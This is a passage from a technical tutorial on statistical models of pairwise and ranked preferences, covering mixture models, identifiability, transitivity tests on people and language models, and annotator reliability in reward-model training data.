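Maximum likelihood fits one set of scores to everyone's answers, even when people have different scores. Mixture models, such as the mixed logit model described earlier, instead give each group of people its own worths. With π(z) again the share of group z and w(z,i) its worth for option i, a mixture of Bradley–Terry models has the pairwise probabilities

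p(i,j) = the sum over all groups z of π(z) × w(z,i)/(w(z,i) + w(z,j)).

Likewise, a mixture of Plackett–Luce models gives each ranking the probability

P(σ) = the sum over all groups z of π(z) × P(σ|z),

where P(σ|z) is the Plackett–Luce probability with group z's worths. Analysts fit these mixtures to voters, shoppers and, as a later section describes, language models' own choices.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not generally a Bradley–Terry model. For example, a mixture of three groups with extreme worths can approximate the majority cycle from the first section. Mixtures are more flexible, but Fang and colleagues call them "notoriously difficult to analyze", partly because different mixtures can produce the same data.

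### Fitting by expectation–maximisation

We don't know which group each person belongs to or what each group's worths are, but we could estimate either from the other. Expectation–maximisation starts from a guess and alternates between working out which group each person probably belongs to and fitting each group's worths separately.

Suppose two groups are currently estimated to be of equal size, the first with worths of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and the second with worths of 1, 2 and 3. Someone ranks A≻B≻C. This ranking has probability 1/3 in the first group and 1/15 in the second, so the person belongs to the first group with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/15) = 5/6. The algorithm then refits both groups, counting this ranking as 5/6 of a ranking in the first and 1/6 in the second. Each group's new share is the average probability, across all the people, of belonging to it. The algorithm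 keeps recalculating these probabilities and refitting the groups until the estimates stop changing.

A single comparison gives much less information about group membership. If we know only that someone prefers A to B, the probability that they belong to the group that favours A is 9/14, or about 64%.

No round of expectation–maximisation lowers the likelihood, but the likelihood of a mixture can have several peaks, and the algorithm may stop at a low one. If both groups start with the same worths, every person is equally likely to belong to either, and the groups never separate. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from several starting points. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, add that the algorithm is often slow and that nobody has shown whether it generally converges to the true values as the data grow. Instead, they look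 for the worths and shares that best reproduce the frequencies of selected events, such as "A first and B second". They prove that this method converges to the true values when there are two groups. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, mention a version of expectation–maximisation that models groups of annotators while training a language model.

### Which mixtures the data identify

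A good fit doesn't mean that the groups are real. Here are two populations, each with two Plackett–Luce groups:

| Population | Share of people | Worths of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1, 2, 2 |
| 1 | 80% | 3, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 70% | 4, 3, 3 |
| 2 | 30% | 8, 1, 1 |

In population 1, a fifth of the people favour B and C over A. In population 2, both groups favour A. Yet each ranking is equally common in the two populations: 26% for each ranking with A first, 14.7% for each with A second and 9.3% for each with A last. So we could not determine whether there is a group that favours B and C over A, even with complete rankings from an unlimited number of people.

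The example uses a construction from Zhao, Piech and Xia's *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). They proved that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from full rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options, so two groups need at least four. They also proved that four are enough for two groups. "Identifiable" here means identifiable apart from the groups' names, since swapping the names never changes the data.

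For larger numbers of groups, they proved a weaker property called generic identifiability. It allows exceptions, but only a set of measure zero, so if we drew all the worths and shares at random from a continuous distribution, we would hit an exception with probability zero. In the same sense, two lines drawn at random in a plane cross at one point, although parallel lines exist. With n ≥ 6 options, a Plackett–Luce mixture is generically identifiable if the number of groups is at most ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋!, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That allows six groups with eight options and 24 groups with ten.

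In 2008 Claire Gormley and Brendan Murphy fitted four groups to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. A four-group model needs at least eight options to be identifiable for all parameter values, and the result for almost all parameter values covers only six or more. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit the same ballots equally well, though they have not shown that one does.

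Pair comparisons identify less, because each answer may come from a different person. In Zhao and Xia's counterexample, every option except one, A, has the same worth, say 1. If half the people give A a worth of 4 and half give it 2/3, A beats each other option in 80% of the first group's comparisons and 40% of the second's, or 60% overall. Worths of 9 and 3/7 give 90% and 30%, which is also 60% overall. Adding more options with a worth of 1 doesn't help distinguish the two populations.

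*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that such cases are exceptions. With at least five options, two Bradley–Terry groups are generically identifiable from pairs. Five is a natural threshold because it is the smallest number of options with at least as many pairs as unknowns. With n options, each group has n − 1 unknown score differences, and the groups' shares add one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Four options give seven unknowns but only six pairs, while five give nine unknowns and ten pairs.

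Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the equations as polynomials and used a theorem from algebraic geometry. Every mixture gives at least two solutions, the true one and the same one with the groups' names swapped. If one suitably chosen example has exactly two, so do all others apart from a set of measure zero. For their example, they chose worths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one group and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 in the other, with shares of 30% and 70%, and used a computer algebra program to confirm that it has only two solutions. Each further option adds two unknown worths, which almost always have a unique solution once the others are known.

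For two groups, the results are as follows:

| Answers | Identifiable without exceptions | Generically identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | no | with 5 or more options |
| Choices from menus of three | no | with 4 or more |
| Choices from menus of two, three and four | with 4 or more | with 4 or more |
| Top two in order, plus pairs | with 4 or more | with 4 or more |
| Top three in order | with 4 or more | with 4 or more |

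A real population can be close to an exception of measure zero. If two equally large groups have exactly opposite scores, every pair comes out 50–50. Real groups are never exact opposites, but nearly opposite groups produce win rates close to 50%, and distinguishing 52% from 50% takes thousands of comparisons per pair. A sharply polarised population may therefore be identifiable in theory but impossible to recover from any realistic dataset. The results also assume that the population consists of two groups with the stated kind of noise.

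### Win rate and average utility

Sometimes we only need to know which option is better for people on average, without identifying the groups. Even then, single comparisons can give the wrong answer.

Suppose that 25% of people favour A by 4 units of score and 75% favour B by 1. A has the higher average utility, by 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. But the people who favour A choose it 98% of the time, and the others choose it 27% of the time, so A wins only 0.25 × 98% + 0.75 × 27% = 45% of comparisons. If the minority favoured A by 8, A's lead in average utility would rise to 1.25, but its win rate would rise by less than half a percentage point, because the minority already chooses A 98% of the time and the logistic curve levels off at 100%.

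A population in which everyone favours B by 0.21 produces the same 45%. Even unlimited anonymous comparisons of A and B cannot distinguish this population from the divided one, although the option with the higher average utility differs between the two populations. Shirali and colleagues conclude that no method can learn average utility from anonymous comparisons without further assumptions.

They give an example with summaries of different lengths:

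| Share of people | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| One third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they beat both short and long ones 50.3% of the time. With enough data, a reward model would learn from this tiny margin to give medium summaries the highest score. A later section describes how much such mistakes can lower average utility.

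Instead of maximizing average utility, we might prefer to help the people who are worst off. However, choices don't reveal the zero point of anyone's utilities, so they can't show who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities ranks the options the same way whichever zero points we choose. Equal weights give the average. This supports using the average because choice data could in principle determine it, but it doesn't show that the average is fair.

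### Values that rise and fall together

Another way to describe disagreement is to let the options' values vary together across people, as with the red and blue buses. In the correlated version of Thurstone's model, the values follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and

p(i,j) = Φ((m(i) − m(j))/s(i,j)),

where m(i) is the mean value of option i and s(i,j) is the standard deviation of the difference between the values of i and j. The more strongly two values are correlated, the smaller this standard deviation is. With values that each have a standard deviation of 1, a win rate of 76% could mean that the means differ by 1 and the values are independent, or that the means differ by 0.5 and the values have a correlation of 0.75.

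Comparing more pairs can't determine both the means and the correlations of the options' utilities. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations always fit the same pairwise probabilities. For example, if all the means are equal, every pair is split 50–50 regardless of the correlations.

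Asking people for their favourite of three options reveals correlations between the options' values. Suppose the values of a car, a red bus and a blue bus have equal means and equal standard deviations, and the car's value is independent of the buses' values. The car is the favourite of 33% of people if the buses' values are also independent of each other, 43% if their correlation is 0.8, and 50% if they are always equal.

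In general, the means and correlations are all unknown. With three options, four unknowns remain after we fix the zero point and the unit, but the shares of first choices give only two independent numbers. The proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore also uses pairwise probabilities, which together with those shares determine the probability of every ranking.

We can picture the differences between the values of three options as a point in a plane. Three lines, each marking where two options tie, divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. Pair comparisons give only the probability on each side of each line. The probabilities of the six wedges also determine how the Gaussian distribution is stretched, and only one distribution fits them. With more options, we can use triples that share a pair to put all the estimates on the same scale.

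The result still doesn't identify anything that affects all the options equally, and it depends on the Gaussian assumption. As the second section showed, even choices from every menu generally don't identify an arbitrary ranking distribution when there are four or more options. But where the assumption is reasonable, best-of-three questions let us use a person's past choices to predict their later ones, which a model with independent noise cannot do.

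### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question, as the first section described, can help separate firm disagreement from indecision. Suppose half the people favour A by 2 and half favour B by 2. Each person chooses their favourite 88% of the time, so two answers from the same person agree 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent.

If we know there are two groups of equal size, we can recover their preferences. Let p be a person's probability of choosing A. In the divided population, 39.5% of people choose A both times, so the average of p² is 0.395. The average of p is 0.5, so its variance is 0.395 − 0.5² = 0.145. The two groups' values of p must be 0.5 ± √0.145, or 88% and 12%. If we don't know the groups' sizes, there are three unknowns, and we need a third comparison from each person.

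The additional comparisons can also involve different pairs, which shows how preferences on one pair are linked to preferences on another. In 2014, Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah used several comparisons per person to fit mixtures. Zhang and colleagues note that Oh and Shah's method requires further conditions on the data, so it does not show that every mixture is identifiable.

Two answers from each person do not generally determine average utility. They give the averages of p and p², but a person's difference in utility is log(p/(1 − p)), and its average depends on the whole distribution of p. Shirali and colleagues use a second answer from each annotator to correct the usual training objective, but only approximately.

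### How many repeats are enough

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (October 2026), Aiyer and Shao worked out how many answers are needed to rank language models by average utility. A context is one user with one task, and in each context the user compares one pair of models d times. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and within a context the answers follow Bradley–Terry with a known noise scale. Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models, and a smaller Δ makes the models harder to rank correctly.

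The obvious method estimates the difference in utility in each context by maximum likelihood, limits the estimate to between −1 and 1, and averages over contexts. The result is biased because, if the true difference in a context is 1, for example, chance can make the estimate too low but never too high. Adding more contexts doesn't remove the bias, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of repeats per context. The method can therefore need on the order of 1/Δ² repeats per context.

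Aiyer and Shao give three methods that need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats. When Δ halves, the obvious method may need four times as many repeats, while these methods need a fixed number more.

The harmonic method is the easiest to calculate. If A wins W of the d comparisons, the ordinary estimate of the score difference is log(W/(d − W)), which is infinite when A wins them all. The harmonic method replaces it with

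H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

With three wins out of four, this gives 0.83, compared with log 3 = 1.10. With four wins out of four, it gives 2.08. The replacement works because the true score difference is an infinite sum,

log(p/(1 − p)) = the sum of (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

and the average value of the harmonic estimate is exactly the first d terms. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. They can still be large when some people have very strong preferences. In the earlier example, where 25% favour A by 4 and 75% favour B by 1, the average harmonic estimate favours B until each person has made 14 comparisons.

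The calibrated method starts with the limited maximum likelihood estimate, which has d + 1 possible values, and replaces each value with a corrected one. The corrections bring the average estimate close to the truth for every possible difference in utility. The corrected values may lie outside the range from −1 to 1, which removes the one-sided bias.

The third method, Russian roulette, estimates the terms of the infinite sum directly. The probability that A wins the first k comparisons is p^k, so a run of k wins for A counts as 1/k, a run of k wins for B counts as −1/k, and anything else counts as zero. In each context, the method uses a random number of comparisons, up to d, and gives later terms more weight to make up for the contexts that stop early. Some contexts still need about log(1/Δ) comparisons, but the average number stays constant as Δ shrinks. In simulations with five models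 and gaps as small as 0.002, the average never exceeded 2.24.

No method can do fundamentally better. Given p, the probability of any series of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so we can learn only the averages of p, p², …, p^d from the answers. Because log(p/(1 − p)) is not a polynomial, two populations can agree on those averages but have opposite rankings by average utility. Polynomials approximate this function with an error that falls exponentially with their degree, and Aiyer and Shao used this to prove that about log(1/Δ) repeats are necessary.

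Existing data fall well short of this. The January 2024 data from Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Users also don't usually vote more than once on the same request.

The assumptions are also demanding. The first is that each person's repeated answers are independent, but people remember what they said a minute ago. If everyone repeats their first answer, the harmonic estimate is H(d) for those who first chose A and −H(d) for the rest. Ranking by the average estimate is then the same as ranking by win rate, so in the example B comes first however many times we ask.

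Longer gaps between questions might reduce the effect of memory, but preferences may change in the meantime. Suppose that every person favours A by 4 on a quarter of days and B by 1 on the others. If asked on many different days, each person would choose A 45% of the time, which looks like a mild preference for B, so the original problem now occurs within each person.

The most serious assumption is that everyone has the same noise scale. The methods infer how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently they choose it. If the 25% who favour A are more careful, with half as much noise as everyone else, then choosing A 98% of the time means they favour it by 2 rather than 4, and B has the higher average utility, by 0.25. Repeating the comparisons cannot show whether people care more or make fewer mistakes.

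### Anchor questions and response times

Anchor questions ask about one option at a time, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward model that gives each response a Gaussian distribution of values, with its own mean r and standard deviation s. Two anchor questions can fix the zero point and the unit of these values, which pair comparisons leave undetermined.

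Let the thresholds be t₁ and t₂, with t₁ below t₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which Φ equals the proportions of people who place the response above each threshold. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s z₁.

Suppose "acceptable" is at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If 84% of people call a response at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. If the figures for another response are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is 1. Each response would win half of its comparisons with the other, but the anchors show that people disagree much more about the second.

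In the experiments, the anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The method improved the trained reward models on four datasets with divided preferences, but this doesn't show that people would use the thresholds consistently. One person may call an option "excellent" that another calls "acceptable", so using anchors means assuming common standards instead of a common noise scale.

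Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is, since people often decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. They are easy to record and don't require repeated questions. But an annotator can also answer quickly because they read fast, the text is short, or they aren't paying attention. To use response times, we would need to separate these causes from strength of preference, for example by comparing each person's times on questions of similar length.

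## Testing the models on human and machine choices

Every model of preference rules out some patterns of choice, and researchers have tried hard to find people who produce them. In the most famous attempt, *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to elicit cyclic preferences.

### Tversky's gambles

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
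| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble had its own card, which showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The chances of neighbouring gambles look nearly the same, so people may ignore the difference and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so they may choose e over a, which completes a cycle.

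Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern went on to the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and the violation was significant for five of them by Tversky's test. In an interview, one student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind, yet the students were almost certain their preferences were transitive.

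Tversky wanted to know whether an experimenter could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are. Among 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, but only 6 did when the differences in the chances of winning were doubled.

Tversky's statistical analysis remained controversial because it did not allow each person to have a different true order, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. For the student above, his misfit statistic of 11.8 is for the order a≻b≻c≻d≻e, but the order b≻c≻d≻e≻a fits better, with a misfit of 9.3. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the test with each person's best order and a more suitable reference distribution, and only one of the eight students still showed a significant violation.

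### Cycles or changing preferences

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* that one person whose ranking changes can produce the same cycles as a population whose members disagree. They imagine an academic who always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of three meeting places changes with the day. Her choices follow a transitive ranking every day, but over many weeks they form a majority cycle.

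They therefore tested whether each person's choices fit a mixture of rankings. Davis-Stober and colleagues call this the first statistically adequate test of that model. With five options, the triangle inequalities are a complete test of the model. The model is also restrictive, since only about 5% of all conceivable tables of pairwise probabilities for five options fit it, compared with about 12% that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

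In Tversky's data, the student above chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and e over a 85%. These add up to 215%, more than the limit of 200%. But with 20 answers per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 16 percentage points, so this excess alone is weak evidence that the student's true choice probabilities violate the limit.

Regenwetter and colleagues ran a new experiment with 18 people and sets of five options, and reconsidered data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found significant violations of the triangle inequalities in about 5% of cases, the rate a test at the 5% level would produce if everyone's choices fit the model. They concluded that data from many studies designed to elicit cycles are consistent with transitive preferences.

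They also criticised the common practice of counting cycles. Suppose someone comparing the numbers from 0 to 101 prefers the higher number in every pair but one. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, the preferences contain one cycle of three numbers. If it is preferring 0 to 101, they contain 100 such cycles, although in both cases reversing one answer would restore a perfect ranking. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), commenting on a study of the brain activity behind intransitive choices, similarly criticise an index of intransitivity that is not based on a model of choice.

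The mixture model distinguishes unstable preferences from intransitive ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) applied it to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose up to 15 times between each pair drawn from five items. The patients' choices changed unusually often but still fit a mixture of rankings.

Passing the test does not prove that someone's preferences are always transitive. A person who follows the cycle A≻B≻C≻A half the time and the reverse cycle the other half chooses each option in every pair 50% of the time. A mixture of rankings fits these percentages perfectly, even though the person's preferences are never transitive.

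The test also assumes that a person's answers are independent and that the mixture stays the same throughout the experiment. In 2012 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum reanalysed the new data and reported significant departures from these assumptions for eight of the 18 participants. Regenwetter and others replied that Birnbaum's tests had unknown error rates and gave inconsistent results for the same participant. Some people may still have cyclic preferences about specially designed gambles, but there is little good evidence that such preferences are common.

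### How much data a test needs

The tests so far allow for almost any noise or any mixture. Bradley–Terry is much narrower, so it is easier to refute. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, worked out how large a departure from it a test can detect. They measure the departure by the typical difference between the true pairwise probabilities and the closest ones that Bradley–Terry allows. If there are n options and each pair meets k times, the smallest detectable departure is of the order of

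1/√(nk).

No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With 50 options and eight comparisons per pair, the formula gives 5 percentage points, although the standard error for a single pair is about 18 points. The test can detect departures too small to see in any one pair because it sums the squared deviations over all 1,225 pairs and subtracts the expected contribution from sampling noise. Real departures accumulate in this sum, while the noise in different pairs partly cancels.

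Independence of irrelevant alternatives is much harder to test in general. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that a test able to detect every kind of violation of a given size needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options. Twenty options form more than a million menus, and small violations can be spread across them so that they barely change any simple total. A dataset may therefore pass a general test only because it is too small to reveal a violation.

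A researcher who knows which menus to check needs less data. If adding a decoy raises an option's share from 36% to 46%, as in the pen experiment, a test with about 375 people in each group has a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. Seshadri and Ugander's bounds on the data required are also much lower when the test covers only violations on a limited collection of menus, such as pairs.

After a model fails a test, we still need to know how the failure affects its results. In the snack data from the first section, with equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks fruit snacks above M&M's because fruit snacks have more total wins, even though M&M's won 58% of the direct comparisons between the two.

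In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) split the log odds for each pair into a difference in scores and a cyclic remainder. For the snacks, the log odds around the cycle sum to 1.53, so the cyclic part is 0.51 for each of the three pairs. Their method estimates both parts with a measure of uncertainty, and shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it. It can also attribute some of the cyclic part to known features of the pairs.

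### Language models with 50 options

Unlike people, language models can be asked each question with no memory of their earlier answers, because researchers can start a new conversation each time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each set, with four wordings of the instructions, both orders of presentation, and random letters as labels.

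Chawla and colleagues first ordered the items by Borda score, here an item's average win rate against all the others. For every three items i, j and k in that order, they measured how far p(i,k) fell short of the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k). Strong stochastic transitivity implies no shortfall, apart from sampling noise. To estimate this noise, they fitted a curve that makes each win rate an increasing function of the difference in Borda scores, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

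The observed shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all cases, and remained so when the wording and order of presentation were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

This rules out random utility models in which each option has one score and all options have independent noise with the same distribution. It does not rule out every random utility model, although Chawla and colleagues state that it does. Other random utility models can violate strong stochastic transitivity, for example if rankings differ or if some options have noisier values than others. The simulation is also an approximation, since differences in Borda score track differences in the underlying scores best when those scores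 are close together.

Chawla and colleagues' explanation is itself a random utility model. In their mixture, the language model draws one of up to five components for each answer, and each component has its own Bradley–Terry scores. With some probability, the answer is a coin toss that doesn't depend on those scores. The table shows the effective number of components, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. The excess is the average shortfall beyond what the simulations predict, in percentage points.

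| Model | Moral choices: excess | Components | City sizes: excess | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 | 1.7 | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 | 1.7 | 2.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 | 3.0 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 | 0.02 | 1.11 |

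Some components are easy to interpret. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas, a component with 59% of the weight favored protecting children and pregnant women, while one with 26% favored protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single component, similar to the larger human one. On questions of fact, the components seem instead to reflect persistent confusion about particular items. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two components and 41st in its main one.

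The mixture generally predicted the results of held-out pairs at least as well as Bradley–Terry. It improved predictions most for moral choices and half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and city sizes. But mixtures cannot explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put practically all the weight on one component, which by itself cannot violate strong stochastic transitivity. OLMo 3 7B's choices about half-lives are an example, with an excess of 7.7 points.

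Chawla and colleagues tested whether the method recovers the right components by applying it to artificial data from mixtures of one, two, three and five components. It usually recovered up to three components well. With five, it found the main component but estimated the smaller ones less accurately, especially when the components had similar scores. When coin tosses dominated, it failed for any number of components. The two values near 5 in the table are therefore among the least certain. Four of the 28 fits, including Qwen 2.5 14B's for moral choices, also had convergence problems.

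Even this check gave the method an advantage, because the artificial data came from the same kind of mixture that the method fits. Real answers might instead come from a single component with correlated noise, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a mixture.

### Moral values and investments

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choices of five language models fit a mixture of rankings, with no restriction on which rankings. The researchers asked each model which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The six sets of seven acts ranged from more to less severe, and each model saw every pair in both orders. This gave 60 tables of 21 pairwise probabilities. The researchers read the probabilities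 that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the first word of its reply, so they did not have to estimate them from repeated answers.

Of the 60 tables, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and in eight the model followed one order with at least 90% probability on every pair. Only 13 fit a mixture of rankings, which Wasson and colleagues tested by computing whether any weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings would reproduce each table.

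This result is evidence against mixtures as a general explanation of language models' choices, but the test is very strict. There is no sampling error to allow for, so even a tiny excess counts as a failure. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C with 99% probability, and A to C with 97%, is almost perfectly consistent but fails by one percentage point.

The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the two acts in every question changed either the model's ranking of the principles or its violations of transitivity. In one set, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel worst of the seven acts in one order and second least bad in the other.

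Averaging each model's 12 tables hid these problems. The averages for four of the five models satisfied weak transitivity and fit a mixture of rankings, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini's average fit a mixture although none of its 12 tables did. Violations in opposite directions can cancel in an average, as the two opposite cycles did earlier, so averaging can make a model look like a mixture of rankings when it isn't one. Averaging can't hide a true mixture, because an average of tables that fit mixtures always fits one too.

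Language models were more consistent when choosing investments. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on portfolios described by expected return and risk. All twelve always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third 86% to 100% of the time.

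Two differences may explain why these choices looked much more orderly than the moral ones. Portfolios described by two numbers are easier to put on one scale than moral violations. Buchanan and Foster also averaged out the effect of presentation order before testing transitivity. That effect was often extreme, and when both portfolios were identical, several models chose the same label almost every time.

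Independence of irrelevant alternatives did much worse. A language model can violate this property even though it uses the Luce formula to turn its internal scores for the possible next words into probabilities. Adding an option to the menu changes the text that the model reads, which can change all the scores.

Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio worse than the other two, and measured how much the odds of choosing one of those two over the other changed. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 as the change grows. The average index ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, an index of 0.92 would mean that the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and an index of 0.12 would mean a factor of about 15. The index doesn't measure the direction of the change, so it doesn't show whether the third portfolio had an attraction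 effect.

All the models in both studies answered without reasoning first. Models that reason first may be more consistent, but they may also reach different conclusions.

### Answers without a preference behind them

People who choose at random would pass nearly all these tests, because their choices fit the Luce model with equal scores. A good fit therefore does not show that anyone had a preference.

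Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of the human choices used to train language models may not express settled preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. When political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times, the correlation on several issues was low. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Someone may choose A over B but give B the higher rating, or respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to the equivalent 10% death rate.

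Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two datasets in which annotators gave ratings from 0 to 100. In the first, they found 44 cases where an annotator rated the same exchange more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 inconsistent answers (57%) reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected a preference constructed on the spot. The 57% covers only inconsistent answers, so it does not mean that most annotations reflect no real preference. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

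In the second dataset, annotators rated how harmful various requests were. For requests with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

More consistent annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement on 18.6% of the requests. This does not prove that the consistent annotators were right, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

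Both datasets contain ratings rather than pair comparisons, and some of the inconsistency may come from using the scale differently on different days. Comparisons avoid that problem, but an annotator with no preference still has to pick one of the two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, do record stable preferences. They are more concerned about controversial or ambiguous questions. They propose four checks:

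| Check | Possible problem if answers differ |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same question in a later session | The annotator has no preference |
| Change the wording but not the meaning | The annotator constructs a preference from the wording |
| Swap the order of the responses | The annotator is answering carelessly |
| Compare how groups of annotators answer several questions about the same quality | The groups understand the quality differently |

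Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. This is their answer to the possible objections that careless annotators cause the inconsistencies or that a richer noise model could account for them. They argue that developers should discard or give less weight to answers with no preference behind them, but should rewrite questions that people misunderstand. Whether such filtering produces better reward models remains untested.

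The checks do not have to cover a whole dataset, since repeating a small share of the questions would give some indication of how reliable the answers are. But repetition does not show whether annotators interpret the questions in the same way. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even if others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". To discover such differences, researchers have to compare groups of annotators or ask them how they understood the instructions.

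## Training and ranking language models with comparisons

Each time an annotator marks the better of two responses, the developer records a triplet: the prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. A reward model computes a score r(x, y) from the text of the prompt and the response. Fitting a separate score for each response would be of little use, because most responses appear in only a few comparisons and a language model rarely writes exactly the same text twice.

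### From a click to a score

Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of the annotator's choice is s(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where s is the logistic function. The training loss for the triplet is minus the logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log s(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

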